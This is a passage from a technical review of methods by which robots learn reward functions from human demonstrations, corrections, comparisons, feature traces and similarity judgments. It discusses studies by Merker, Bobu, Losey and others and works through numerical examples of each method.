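The robot scores each candidate set of unattended features by multiplying the probabilities of the individual variances, and picks the most probable set. This assumes that the features vary independently once attention is known, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that real features are often correlated. For example, if the laptop sits right in front of the owner, keeping the cup away from her body also keeps it at a steady distance from the laptop, so the robot will infer that she was attending to the laptop even if she never thought about it.

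Poor coverage could bias the detector in the same direction. Merker and colleagues mention obstacles at the edge of the workspace as another reason why demonstrations may reveal little about a feature. But if the laptop is in a far corner, every path stays about equally far from it, so the variance is low and the robot may infer that the human demonstrator controlled a distance she had no chance to vary. Simulating the reference demonstrators on the same table with the laptop in the same corner should reveal the problem, because the two reference distributions would nearly coincide.

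### Which features to ask about

Even at 49 to 1, the robot has learned only that the distance varied freely. The same would be true of her distance to a fork, and asking about every fork would waste her time.

Merker and colleagues therefore use a language model as a prior over which features matter. In their test, GPT-5.2 judged eight features one at a time. They prompted it to accept a feature only if ignoring it would commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome, and to reject doubtful ones. The robot then looked for unattended features only among the accepted ones. This filtering also reduces computation, since eight features have 256 subsets and four have 16.

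The filter reflects what a typical person wants, so it can exclude features that matter to someone with different preferences. If the bowl on the table belonged to the owner's grandmother, the language model will probably still reject "distance to the bowl", so the robot will never ask about it, however much that distance varies.

For each remaining feature, the robot fills in a template to produce a sentence such as "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." It then asks for a few more demonstrations that focus on that feature.

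### Learning from two kinds of demonstration

Pooling the old and new demonstrations would bring back the original problem. Suppose the hand averaged 0.3 meters from the laptop in the first ten demonstrations and 0.6 in five targeted ones. The pooled average is 0.4, so a learner that matches it would pass closer to the laptop than the owner did when she was paying attention.

The method avoids this by giving each set its own rationality coefficients. In the first ten demonstrations, β is low for the laptop and high for everything else, and in the targeted ones it is the reverse. The laptop weight then comes mostly from the 0.6, and the weight on keeping the cup upright mostly from the first ten demonstrations, when she was watching the cup.

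Merker and colleagues tested the whole procedure on a simulated seven-jointed arm carrying coffee. The reward depended on distance to a laptop, distance to a person, height above the table and the tilt of the cup. A simulated demonstrator gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of these features, followed by up to five targeted ones. They scored the learned reward by the average true reward of the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest.

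Asking about the detected features worked better than asking about random ones for each of the four features and for all six pairs, though the size of the gain varied. The gain mattered least for table height. Demonstrators who ignored that feature happened to do well on it anyway, so the learned reward was already good before the robot asked anything. The advantage remained after four irrelevant features were added (distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker), but a random question about one feature then had only a one-in-eight chance of picking the right one, which made random questioning a weaker baseline.

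The simulated demonstrators also ignored everything except the feature in question when they gave targeted demonstrations. Merker and colleagues call this conservative, since a real person would probably still keep the cup fairly level. But this choice also makes the simulated person behave just as the weighting scheme assumes.

### Twelve people and a real arm

In the user study, 12 people guided a Franka robot arm under three conditions. In the first, the robot asked for a demonstration without comment. In the second, it first performed the motion it rated best, and in the third, it named the uncertain feature. Each person gave three demonstrations for each of two features, distance to a person and distance to the laptop. The robot always named the right feature, so the study tested the way it asked for demonstrations but not its ability to detect which feature was uncertain.

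| | No comment | Robot performs its motion first | Robot names the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in reward (1 = full range of test trajectories) | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
| Workload (0–100) | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The gain in reward was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it was only about 2% of the range, and nearly all of it depended on the weighting. Without weighting, the demonstrations that followed a named feature changed the reward by −0.017, about as much as the other demonstrations did. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. Naming a feature is useful largely because it tells the learner what the person was attending to.

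Naming the uncertain feature changed what people attended to. Merker and colleagues report that, of the 24 tasks in each condition, participants said they had emphasized the uncertain feature in 23 when the robot named it and in 15 when they had to work it out from the robot's motion. When the robot named the feature, they emphasized nothing else in 12 tasks, which happened once in the other two conditions combined. They also paid less attention to the other features. The spread between participants on those features was 1.1 to 3.4 times as large as in the other conditions, and an unweighted learner would wrongly infer from it that people were indifferent to those features.

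The wording of the question caused a separate problem. Some participants took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others kept the arm as far away as they could. The average distance to the laptop hardly changed, but the standard deviation between participants rose from 0.062 without comment to 0.137. For distance to a person, the standard deviation rose from 0.022 to 0.099. All participants had heard the same goals beforehand, so a robot could learn different weights from people who wanted the same thing. Merker and colleagues suggest showing the intended behavior along with the name of the feature.

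### Comparisons instead of more demonstrations

Giving another demonstration would require the owner to repeat something she has already found difficult. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues keep the detector but have the robot show her pairs of trajectories, so she only has to choose one from each pair.

The robot first corrects the belief about the feature weights that it formed from the demonstrations. It approximates this belief as a normal distribution, then keeps it for the features the person attended to, discards it for unattended features, and holds the weights of irrelevant features near zero.

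Suppose the owner's unattended demonstrations happened to pass close to the laptop and gave the robot a laptop weight of −0.5, with a standard error of 0.2. Her later comparisons alone give +0.5 with the same standard error. If the robot combines the two estimates, it gets 0 and ignores the laptop. If it discards the first, it gets 0.5. Discarding the first estimate also helps the robot choose questions, because it picks pairs by information gain. Most of its remaining uncertainty is then about the laptop, so it picks pairs that differ in distance to the laptop.

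In two simulated scenes, this method beat ordinary active comparisons by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of scene and unattended features. The largest gap was 30.8%. Much of the benefit came from discarding the misleading belief, since shrinking only the irrelevant weights gave a smaller gain.

Merker and colleagues also tested the method, with simulated answers, on a real robot arm carrying a knife through a kitchen with a cat. When the demonstrations had ignored distance to the cat, the arm carried the knife substantially closer to the cat after ten comparisons with an ordinary learner than with the new method. When the demonstrations had instead ignored where the knife pointed, the two did equally well, because the available trajectories varied so widely in direction that even the ordinary learner found plenty of informative pairs.

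If the detector wrongly flags a feature that the person attended to, the robot discards good information and has to ask a few more questions to recover it. Missing a feature that the person didn't attend to is probably worse, because the robot would remain confident in a false belief and the question selector would be unlikely to test it.

Telling people which feature to focus on also has a drawback. The simulated decline after many such questions occurs because the length of the weight vector is capped at 1. Suppose the uprightness weight starts at 0.8 and the answers raise the laptop weight to 0.9. The uprightness weight can then be at most $\sqrt{1 - 0.81} \approx 0.44$, so the laptop counts about twice as much as uprightness, even though no answer compared the two.

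Comparisons were much less tiring. Participants rated the physical demand of comparisons at 3.8 out of 100, while a separate group had rated targeted demonstrations at 31.7. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, found that five demonstrations narrowed down the possible weights more than five comparisons, but that comparisons did better with unlimited data. Their analysis assumes that each demonstration is optimal on every feature. That assumption fails when an owner ignores the laptop while demonstrating, so demonstrations may lose their advantage for the features in question here.

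### When one push changes several features

Corrections also leave weights undetermined because one movement can change features the person didn't mean to change. The owner pulls the arm down because the cup is too high, and in doing so pulls it toward herself. If the feature for closeness to the table rises by 0.6 and the one for distance from her body falls by 0.3, the usual update with a learning rate of 0.5 adds 0.3 to the first weight and subtracts 0.15 from the second. The robot then acts as if she wants the coffee close to her.

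In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues assume that each correction is about a single feature, most likely the one that changed most. The robot then updates only that feature's weight. Updating one feature at a time made no difference for a simulated person whose corrections were exact. For one who tended to pull the arm toward her body by accident, it reduced the average number of time steps with a correction from 5.24 to 3.56. Bajcsy and colleagues also tested the rule on people in a 2018 paper. Those people taught the robot better one feature at a time, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018).

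The rule depends on the scale of the features, so Losey and colleagues normalize them to the same sensitivity. The rule also fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the owner lowers the cup a little but drags it toward herself a lot, the robot learns only the accidental change. An owner who wants the cup both lower and farther away has to teach the two preferences with separate pushes, or at least at separate moments of the same push.

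### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Pushing a robot's arm always moves it relative to everything on the table. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges a virtual copy of the scene until the motion is acceptable.

Changing the scene can separate the laptop from the bowl that always stands beside it. If the owner slides the laptop away by $d$ and leaves the bowl, the reward changes by $w_1 d$, where $w_1$ is the laptop's weight in the reward, so her edit is evidence about the laptop alone. Even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous, which Larian and colleagues give as a more general reason to change the scene.

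*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* includes a test much like this, in which a cup sits next to a laptop and the robot should avoid only the laptop. When trained on corrections to the arm, all the models learned to avoid the area where both objects had been, and none learned that the laptop was the cause. When trained on edits that moved the laptop, one model learned roughly the right feature. That model describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop left is equivalent to moving the hand right. Two models that had to learn such relations avoided too wide an area, and an older method without this information failed to connect the feature to the laptop.

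So far, this work shows that edits can identify *which* object matters. The researchers made the edits themselves, so we don't know what ordinary users would do. Someone who wants a vase and a laptop farther apart might move whichever is lighter. Learning the feature's weight is also future work. The researchers propose having people stop editing when the motion just becomes acceptable, since that reveals how much they value distance compared with avoiding movement.

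### Would she make up a preference?

All these methods choose among features the robot already has. If the owner was steering around something the robot doesn't measure, her distance to the laptop will vary for reasons the robot can't detect, and it will ask her about the laptop. The previous section's checks for a missing feature should therefore come first.

The question may also create the preference it is supposed to uncover. An owner who doesn't care about the laptop hears that the robot is uncertain about it, reasonably assumes that it matters, and carries the cup well clear of it. The robot then learns a large laptop weight. Her first ten demonstrations accurately reflected her indifference, but the weighting scheme makes the learner disregard them on this feature.

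How much the robot learns from her answer depends on how often indifferent people would keep clear of the laptop just because they were asked. Suppose the robot thinks she is equally likely to be indifferent or to have been inattentive, and that an inattentive owner would keep clear 95% of the time once asked. If an indifferent owner would do so only 5% of the time, seeing her keep clear lowers the probability that she is indifferent from 50% to 5%. If an indifferent owner would do so 60% of the time, the probability falls only to 39%.

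Neither user study could measure this, because Merker and colleagues told all participants that every feature mattered. They propose first asking whether the feature matters, but someone who wants to be helpful may say yes to that too. A builder could estimate the size of the problem by occasionally asking about the fork. If the owner starts steering around the fork too, her answers about the laptop deserve less trust.

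Comparisons allow a less suggestive approach. The robot can pick pairs of paths that differ in distance to the laptop, without mentioning the laptop, and make the more distant path slower or less steady so that an indifferent owner has a reason to choose the closer one. In the comparison study, choosing better pairs without an explanation improved the reward about as much as explaining without choosing better pairs. Doing both worked best, but every participant in that study had a reason to care about the feature the robot named. When the robot doesn't know whether the owner cares, it should start by choosing such pairs without an explanation and name the feature only after her choices suggest that it matters.

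## Teaching a missing feature with feature traces

Questions about the laptop don't help if the robot can't measure its distance from the laptop, so the owner has to teach it that feature first. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) have her do this with feature traces, in which she moves the robot's hand from directly above the laptop to a comfortable distance away. After about ten traces, in different directions and from different heights, a neural network has learned a function φ(s) whose value is high when the hand is above the laptop and drops to its lowest where she stopped.

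The robot could instead ask her to rate hundreds of arm positions, but that would take far more work than a trace, which only requires her to get the order of the positions right.

### Turning traces into training data

In a trace, every earlier state should score at least as high as every later one. The method turns each of these pairs into a training example, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the feature in place of the reward:

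$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}, \qquad L_{ord} = -\sum \log P(s \succ s')$$

Suppose the network gives 0.9 to a state above the laptop and 0.4 to a later one. It then assigns 62% probability to the correct order, for a loss of 0.47. If the values were reversed, the loss would be 0.97. A slightly unsteady hand does little harm, because swapping two neighboring states mislabels only one of the 465 pairs in a 31-state trace.

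The ordering loss never compares one trace with another. It would accept a network that scores one trace from 5 down to 3 and another from 2 down to 0, even though both start above the laptop. A second loss therefore compares starts with starts and ends with ends:

$$L_{equiv} = -\sum \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big]$$

$L_{equiv}$ is smallest when the two states have equal values. For example, the loss is 3.10 when two start states have values of 5 and 2, and 1.39 when their values are equal. Training minimizes $L_{ord} + \lambda L_{equiv}$.

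Traces in the experiments of Bobu and colleagues averaged 31 states. Ten traces of that length give 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 equivalence pairs, so the trained feature can still assign very different values to the starts of different traces, or to their ends. Bobu and colleagues therefore include each equivalence pair five times and set λ to 10, which gives these pairs a total weight of 4,500, close to that of the ordered pairs.

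The 4,650 pairs contain less information than 4,650 separate answers would, because the ten traces have only 300 pairs of neighboring states, and the order within those pairs implies the order within all the others.

The pairs also don't record how far apart the states are. If a trace has three states, at 0, 5 and 30 centimeters from the center of the laptop, and the values at the two ends are held fixed, the ordering loss is smallest when the middle state scores halfway between them. The same would be true if the middle state were at 25 centimeters. If the robot records states at regular time intervals, the speed of the owner's hand can therefore change how steeply the learned feature falls. That could distort the trade-off between the laptop and the cup's tilt. Giving traces at different speeds should average out some of the error.

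### Partial traces and a common scale

By default, the method assumes that every trace runs from the feature's highest value to its lowest. This is awkward for some features, so the person can give a trace's start or end value as a percentage of the range. If a trace starts at 30%, training adds 70% of the range to the network's value for that state before comparing it with the other starts. If a trace ends at 30%, training subtracts 30% of the range from the end value.

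The method also rescales the network's output during training, using its highest and lowest values on the training data, so that all learned features have the same range.

### Teaching after a push

In the online version, the robot already has some features and is carrying out a task when the owner pushes it. If the estimated β is below a threshold (0.1 in the experiments), the robot pauses and asks for traces. It adds the new feature with a weight of zero, returns to where it was before the lesson, and learns from the original push again. Earlier robots that detected a missing feature could only ignore the push or stop.

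The robot adjusts its weights as it would after any push, adding α times the change in feature totals. Both versions of the paper print a minus sign where this rule has a plus. The minus sign is correct if the weighted sum is a cost to minimize, but both versions call it a reward. The sign matters here because the learned feature measures *closeness* to the laptop. Suppose the feature's weight starts at 0, α is 0.5, and closeness adds up to 0.9 along the planned path and 0.3 along the pushed one. With the plus sign, the weight becomes −0.3 and the reward penalizes closeness. With the minus sign, it becomes +0.3, which is right for a cost but would send a reward-maximizing robot toward the laptop. The experiments fit the cost reading because they put positive weights on features the person wants low.

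After a lesson, the robot updates only the new feature's weight.

### Teaching every feature from nothing

The offline version starts with an empty feature list. The person teaches each feature with its own set of traces and then gives a few demonstrations, from which the robot learns the weights by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. (The printed update has the same sign problem.)

Traces can teach things that demonstrations leave out. Someone who wants the cup kept away from the laptop will not demonstrate carrying it over the keyboard, so her demonstrations contain no examples of the worst states, but her traces start in those states. A trace also orders individual states, whereas a demonstration is evidence only about the total reward of a path.

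In the theory of Haug and colleagues, a teacher can add features only from a fixed, finite list, because a teacher who could supply any feature could supply the true reward itself. Traces have no such limit, so in principle the owner could teach the whole reward by leading the arm from the worst state overall to the best. But she would have to weigh the cup's tilt against the laptop at every point along the way, which the method is meant to spare her.

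### Six features on a real arm

Bobu and colleagues first tested the method on a seven-jointed arm, with an expert who knew how the algorithm worked.

| Feature | Where the traces start | Where they end |
|---|---|---|
| Height above the table | High above the table | At the table |
| Angle of the cup | Cup upside down | Cup upright |
| Closeness to a laptop | Above its center | 30 cm away |
| Closeness to a laptop that has moved since training | Above its center, in several training positions | 30 cm away |
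| Closeness to a person | Right in front of the person | Farther away in front than at the sides |
| Being above or between two objects | Above an object or on the line between the two | Off to the side |

The expert gave 20 traces for most features and 40 for the moved-laptop and two-object features. The team compared each learned feature with the true formula at 10,000 states spread over the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. With ten, most learned features closely resembled the true ones, except the two-object feature, which had roughly the right shape but lacked detail.

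Twelve people who had not seen the method before then took part in a user study. Because of the pandemic, they used a mouse to drag a simulated arm. After practicing on one feature with feedback, each person gave ten traces for the table, the laptop and closeness to a person. Their features were much better than an untrained network's (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than an expert's in the same simulator (p = 0.096). With so few participants, the lack of a significant difference from the expert can't show that novices teach as well as experts. The participants mostly blamed the interface for their difficulties, and one wrote that "with manual control of the arm it would have been a lot easier."

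All 12 participants had a technical background, 11 were men, and none was over 30. The researchers also told them which feature to teach and showed them a 3D picture of it. The study didn't test whether people can work out for themselves what bothered them, as an owner who has just pushed the arm would have to.

### Comparison with deep inverse reinforcement learning

Bobu and colleagues compared rewards built on taught features with rewards that a network learned end to end from demonstrations, measuring how closely each matched the true reward.

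| Who taught the features | One feature missing | All features taught from nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Expert on the real arm | Traces better (p < 0.0001) | Traces better (p < 0.0001) |
| Novices in the simulator | Traces better (p < 0.0001) | No significant difference |

When one feature was missing, the robot already knew one relevant feature and one irrelevant one. The competing network received these too, along with as many demonstrations as the other learner had traces. A demonstration averaged 61 states and a trace 31, so the network had more data. Its error still didn't fall steadily as demonstrations were added, while the error of the trace-based learner did. (The 2021 paper gives 39 states per trace.)

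When the expert taught everything from scratch, the advantage of feature traces over deep inverse reinforcement learning depended on the task. Deep inverse reinforcement learning eventually did well when only height above the table mattered. When the reward combined two or three features, it did worse than the feature-trace method, even though it had 20 or 30 demonstrations and the feature-trace method had ten traces per feature and two or three demonstrations. Over all three tasks, the paths planned with the two methods did not differ significantly in quality. The difference was significant when the height-only task was excluded, with a reported p of 0.0097, though the reported F statistic implies about 0.017.

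These p-values are weaker evidence than they seem. For the expert comparisons, the team reran the learning many times on different subsets of the same recorded traces and demonstrations. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a lucky subset, but not how much teachers differ.

The null result matters most for anyone who wants ordinary users to build a whole reward. In the task with one missing feature, the known features were exact, so errors in the taught feature could have only a limited effect. When novices taught every feature, the errors combined, and the advantage over learning from demonstrations disappeared.

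However, the comparison gave the demonstrations an advantage, because an expert provided them on the physical arm while novices provided the traces with a mouse. An expert also provided the demonstrations used to set the weights on the novices' features. Bobu and colleagues expect traces to show a clearer advantage when people give them on the physical arm. That is plausible, but testing it would require the same novices to give both traces and demonstrations on a real arm.

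A test by other researchers was less favorable to the trace method. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, used it as a baseline, with ten traces for each missing feature, and their own learner did better whenever a feature was missing. The teacher was simulated and the researchers were testing their own method, but the result suggests that the trace method's advantage over deep inverse reinforcement learning may not extend to every method that works without taught features.

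### Where traces run into trouble

Correlated inputs were a problem even for the expert. A full description of the arm and the objects takes 97 numbers, many of which repeat the same information. The team cut these to 36, with 27 positions and 9 numbers for the hand's orientation. Training on all 36 still gave much worse features for closeness to a person and for the moved laptop, so the main results use either the positions or the orientation, whichever the feature needed. The network learned the missing detail of the two-object feature when it received only the nine coordinates that mattered.

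When it isn't clear which inputs matter, a robot can train one network on each group of inputs, using half the traces, and keep the network that better predicts the other half. This picked the right group about 85% of the time, but a wrong pick made the feature worse. Asking the owner whether the hand's position or its angle matters would probably be easier.

Some features don't suit traces. A hard limit, such as "never cross this line", has no gradual decline to show, and few people would know how to move an arm from "comfortable" to "uncomfortable". Speed is a more basic problem because the networks in these experiments take only the arm's position at a single moment as input, so no number of traces could teach them a feature such as "slow down near a vase".

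Traces can also be risky to give, since they start in the states the person most wants to avoid. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* recommends recording them with a virtual robot in extended reality, which avoids physical risks such as holding a cup of coffee over a laptop.

A learned feature may also stop working when the scene changes. If the laptop was in the same place in every trace, the feature can be wrong once somebody moves the laptop, and the owner's next push will look like a sign of another missing feature. In *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the robot instead looks for the existing feature that no longer fits and corrects it for the object's new position.

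Because a bad feature can harm the reward, the robot should check a new one before relying on it. Bobu and colleagues suggest estimating β again with the feature included. If the original push still looks inefficient, the lesson probably failed or taught the wrong feature. They also suggest showing the owner the feature, or some behavior based on it, and letting her decide whether to accept the feature.

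### Choosing where to start

The owner has to provide traces that cover the space around the laptop. If all her traces go left, the network has to extrapolate to the right. Bobu and colleagues propose that the robot choose the starting states by training several networks on the traces so far and asking for a new trace where their outputs differ most. If five networks all give about 0.8 in front of the laptop but range from 0.1 to 0.9 behind it, the robot would ask for the next trace to start behind it. Both versions of the paper leave this as future work.

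*Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* did test active selection, though for yes-or-no labels. The person sees a simulated scene with two objects and labels it 1 if, for example, one is above the other. In random scenes, seven of the nine concepts had only about eight positive examples for every 100 negative ones. The robot therefore used a mix of random scenes, scenes where its current network's prediction was uncertain, and slightly altered copies of scenes with the rarer label. This helped considerably on the concepts with few positives.

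The person can instead arrange the scenes herself, as she does with traces. This gave better data than labeling random scenes for most concepts, but an expert needed ten minutes to arrange 100 scenes and two minutes to label 100.

### From exact positions to camera data

The trace experiments gave the network the exact position of every object. In a real kitchen, the robot may have only a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces visible to its camera. Learning a concept directly from point clouds takes thousands of labels.

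*Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries* reduces the human work with a simulator, which provides both the exact positions and the camera's view. A small network first learns the concept from the exact positions and the person's labels. It then labels 80,000 more simulated scenes, and a second network learns from those to recognize the concept in point clouds.

With 500 human labels, the second network classified at least 80% of test scenes correctly for most concepts, where guessing would get 50%. A network trained on point clouds with only the human labels reached about 70% on the three simplest concepts, but did no better than guessing on the other six, such as whether a mug is upright or an object is in front of another. The learned concepts also worked on a real arm with new objects, although the arm sometimes bumped one object into the other because the planner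 ignored collisions.

However, the labels came from a simulated person. The small network still worked with random errors in up to about 10% of them, but a real person's errors may not be random. If she takes "near" to mean within 50 centimeters when she labels but within 20 when she uses the robot, the mistake will carry over to all 80,000 scenes through the small network.

In principle, traces could replace labels for training the small network. They would suit "near" better than "upright", because a yes-or-no label doesn't record the difference between 5 and 25 centimeters.

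### Features that matter only sometimes

The owner may want a full cup kept away from the laptop and not care about an empty one. No single weight on closeness is right for both. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, keep the weight fixed and let the context change the feature. Their calibrated feature takes the original feature and the whole state and returns an adjusted value:

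$$\phi'_i(s) = f_i\big(\phi_i(s),\, s\big)$$

For an empty cup, $f$ should return about the same value at every distance from the laptop, so distance no longer affects the robot's choice. For a full cup, the value should change sharply near the laptop.

To teach this, the robot shows the person two states and asks her in which one it better respects a particular feature. She might prefer an empty cup close to the laptop to a full one in the same place. She can also say the two states are equal, for example when the feature is distance from a stove and the stove is off in both. Training uses much the same two losses as for traces, one for ordered pairs and one for ties.

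The simulated experiments had a robot carry a block, a cup or a utensil, with context such as the block's weight or the stove's heat. The team compared calibrated features with networks trained on the same number of questions, 100 or 300, about overall preferences. Both then learned new rewards from a few more comparisons. With five to ten of these, calibrated features improved accuracy by up to 15% when only one feature depended on context. The gap narrowed when all three features did. The team also reports that calibrated features needed a tenth as many comparisons to reach the same accuracy, but this count leaves out the earlier questions.

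In an in-person study, 12 people answered 100 questions for each of two features and rated the results without knowing which model was which. They rated the calibrated features significantly higher than the original ones, even after 25 questions. Ratings rose again at 50 and then leveled off. Participants differed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. Six shared roughly the same preference, and the other six described five variations, so a single setting for everyone would be wrong for many of them.

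In the simulations with continuous contexts, the method did worst when the stove was off or the cup was empty. The learned features should have been flat in those cases but were not, because too few of the randomly chosen pairs covered them. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest borrowing from feature traces to collect denser data in such contexts.

*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* tries a similar approach. It uses ordinary traces that move away from a laptop while the robot carries an open cup, and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed cup. Every state along a "no preference" trace should score the same. Two of the paper's three new models had almost no error for the closed cup. The original trace method learned the same feature for both cups because its inputs don't include whether a cup is open.

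## Teaching what should not matter with similarity judgments and counterfactuals

To give a feature trace, the owner needs a single feature in mind and a way to show it, but people can't always break down what they care about into single features. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives people the simpler task of watching three trajectories and picking the two most alike. If someone pairs two paths that look quite different but both keep the cup level and far from the laptop, the robot learns that the paths' other differences don't matter.

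### From judgments to distances

A neural network φ turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, six in the simulations. The distance $d$ between two trajectories is the squared distance between their lists. If the person pairs trajectories $A$ and $P$ and leaves out $N$, the triplet loss is

$$L = \max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big)$$

where the margin α says how much closer the similar pair should be. If $A$ is 0.9 from $P$ and 0.7 from $N$, and the margin is 0.2, the loss is 0.9 − 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.4. Training reduces it by pulling $A$ and $P$ together and pushing $N$ away. The loss reaches zero when $A$ is closer to $P$ than to $N$ by at least 0.2.

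The two members of the pair are interchangeable, so the method adds the same term with $A$ and $P$ exchanged. If the distance from $P$ to $N$ is 1.3, the second term is zero and the total stays at 0.4.

The person never says which trajectory is better, so the robot still has to learn a reward from comparisons, using φ's output as its features. But it can reuse φ when her preferences change. For example, she may want her favorite mug carried low, in case the robot drops it, and other things carried high, so height matters in both cases but with opposite signs. However, φ's outputs have no names, so she can't inspect them and the robot can't ask her about them.

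### Do similarity judgments find the right features?

Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a small grid and a simulated robot arm, each with four true features. Each arm trajectory was represented by 2,037 numbers. A simulated person picked the two trajectories whose true features were closest. They compared the method with a network that learned to compress and reconstruct trajectories, networks trained on preferences from one or many simulated people, and an untrained network with random weights.

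With 1,000 queries, similarity judgments gave the best features in both environments, and the rewards built on those features were the most accurate on new comparisons. With only 100 queries in the arm environment, similarity judgments did no better than the untrained network. The untrained network often beat the networks trained on preferences, probably because causal confusion had made those networks a biased starting point.

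In the user study, ten people, most with a technical background, each answered 100 similarity queries and 100 comparisons. The features learned from all 1,000 similarity answers predicted the true features about twice as well as an untrained network's did, and they also led to better predictions of people's choices (p = 0.02). Results for a person were nearly the same when the team left out that person's own similarity answers. Owners could therefore share the work of training φ, which can take hundreds of answers.

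However, the improvement was much smaller than in simulation, and the study compared the method only with the untrained network. We don't know if people would have done better by spending the same time on feature traces.

### Similar for what purpose?

Suppose the robot shows the owner these three trajectories, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Trajectory | Uprightness | Distance from the laptop |
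|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| R | 0.4 | 0.3 |

P is equally far from Q and R, at a squared distance of 0.37. If the owner imagines a full cup, she will probably pair P with Q, because both keep it nearly level. If she imagines an empty one, she may pair P with R, because both pass close to the laptop. When the data contain both answers, the network cannot satisfy both, and the two loss terms that start from P add up to at least 0.4 at a margin of 0.2, whatever distances it learns.

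Some participants reported trouble trading off the two features, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that similarity judgments may not be independent of preferences. They had also told participants beforehand which two features mattered and described several situations, so they partly created the representation they then measured.

An owner who always imagines a full cup could cause a worse problem than contradictory answers. She would ignore the laptop when judging similarity, and φ might stop recording the distance to it. Later comparisons couldn't restore that information, because the method worked best when φ stayed fixed during reward learning. The robot would then lack a feature that its raw input contained. Asking her about several situations should help. Similarity judgments also can't separate the laptop from a bowl that always stands beside it.

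### Similarity data from browsing

Answering 100 similarity queries is tedious and gives the owner no immediate benefit. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) instead uses data from people who are already customizing a robot. In the study, 25 people chose animations, sounds and head movements for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helps find lost items. They could browse up to 100 options at a time and try the interesting ones on the robot.

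The method treats two options that someone tried, or two that she ignored, as more alike than one she tried and one she ignored, and trains on the triplet loss. Trying an option took nine seconds on average, while choosing a favorite from three options took 27. The researchers didn't compare the method with similarity queries, so how much time it saves over them is unknown.

A few clicks can produce many triplets of doubtful quality. If someone tries ten options out of 100, her choices yield 44,100 possible triplets, and 40,050 of them pair two options she ignored. She may have ignored a siren because it was loud and a lullaby because it was slow, but training will still treat them as similar. Data from many people should reduce this problem, since they ignore different things for different reasons.

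To test the features, Dennler and colleagues had 42 other people rank Kuri's behaviors. In 13 of 15 combinations of signal type and number of features, the method whose features best supported a simple linear reward used the browsing data. In 12 of those 13, it also trained the network to reconstruct the behaviors. Browsing data therefore seem more useful as an addition to other training than as a replacement.

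The approach is harder to apply to the coffee robot. People can judge an animation from one frame, but they would have to watch an arm's whole path before deciding to ignore it. An owner who already has a favorite setting also has little reason to browse.

### Showing what would have worked

With similarity judgments, the robot has to infer which differences the person ignored. It can instead show the person one difference and ask about it. *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation* (Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs but crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. She sees the crash but can't tell whether the cause was the glass, the coffee table or the mug's position.

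She first demonstrates what the robot should have done. The system then edits the scene, for example by changing an object's color or removing it, and runs the robot's policy on each version. It looks for the smallest edit after which the policy does nearly what she did:

$$\min_{\text{edits}} \; (\text{number of properties changed}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad |a_t^{cf} - a_t^{h}| < \varepsilon \;\text{ at every step } t$$

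Here $a_t^{h}$ is her action at step $t$ and $a_t^{cf}$ is the policy's action in the edited scene. If the robot succeeds with a ceramic mug, the system shows her that run as a counterfactual demonstration. She learns from it that the policy depends on the material, and only she can say whether the material should matter.

If she says the material is irrelevant, the system makes a copy of her demonstration for every other material and retrains the policy on the copies. One of the test environments had 81 colors, so telling the system that color doesn't matter could turn one demonstration into 81. The method corrects a policy directly instead of learning a reward, but a reward model could use the same invariance.

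In a study, 20 people each did 12 tasks and identified the cause of a failure more accurately after seeing a counterfactual (p < 0.001 in all three environments). The gain was largest in the environment with the most properties to choose from. Everyone answered each task first without the counterfactual and then with it, so some of the gain may come from seeing the task twice. This is unlikely to explain most of the gain, because the counterfactual nearly reveals the answer.

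People found it harder to say whether the property should matter. The researchers assigned the goals, and when a goal depended on the property, such as "go to the blue object", participants recognized this 79% of the time. If someone wrongly says that color is irrelevant, the system generates up to 80 false copies and trains the robot to ignore the one thing that identified the right object.

The method also needs an image editor and a list of properties to edit. Peng and colleagues searched exhaustively, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of simultaneous edits grows. With five objects, 29 shapes and 81 colors, there are 540 ways to change one shape or color, but about 128,000 ways to change two.

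### Marking the parts of an image that matter

Sometimes a person can more easily mark what *does* matter and let the system treat the rest as irrelevant. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), people watch an agent play a video game, judge its actions as good or bad, and mark the objects that each judgment depends on. An object detector draws boxes around the objects, so people mostly just deselect the irrelevant ones.

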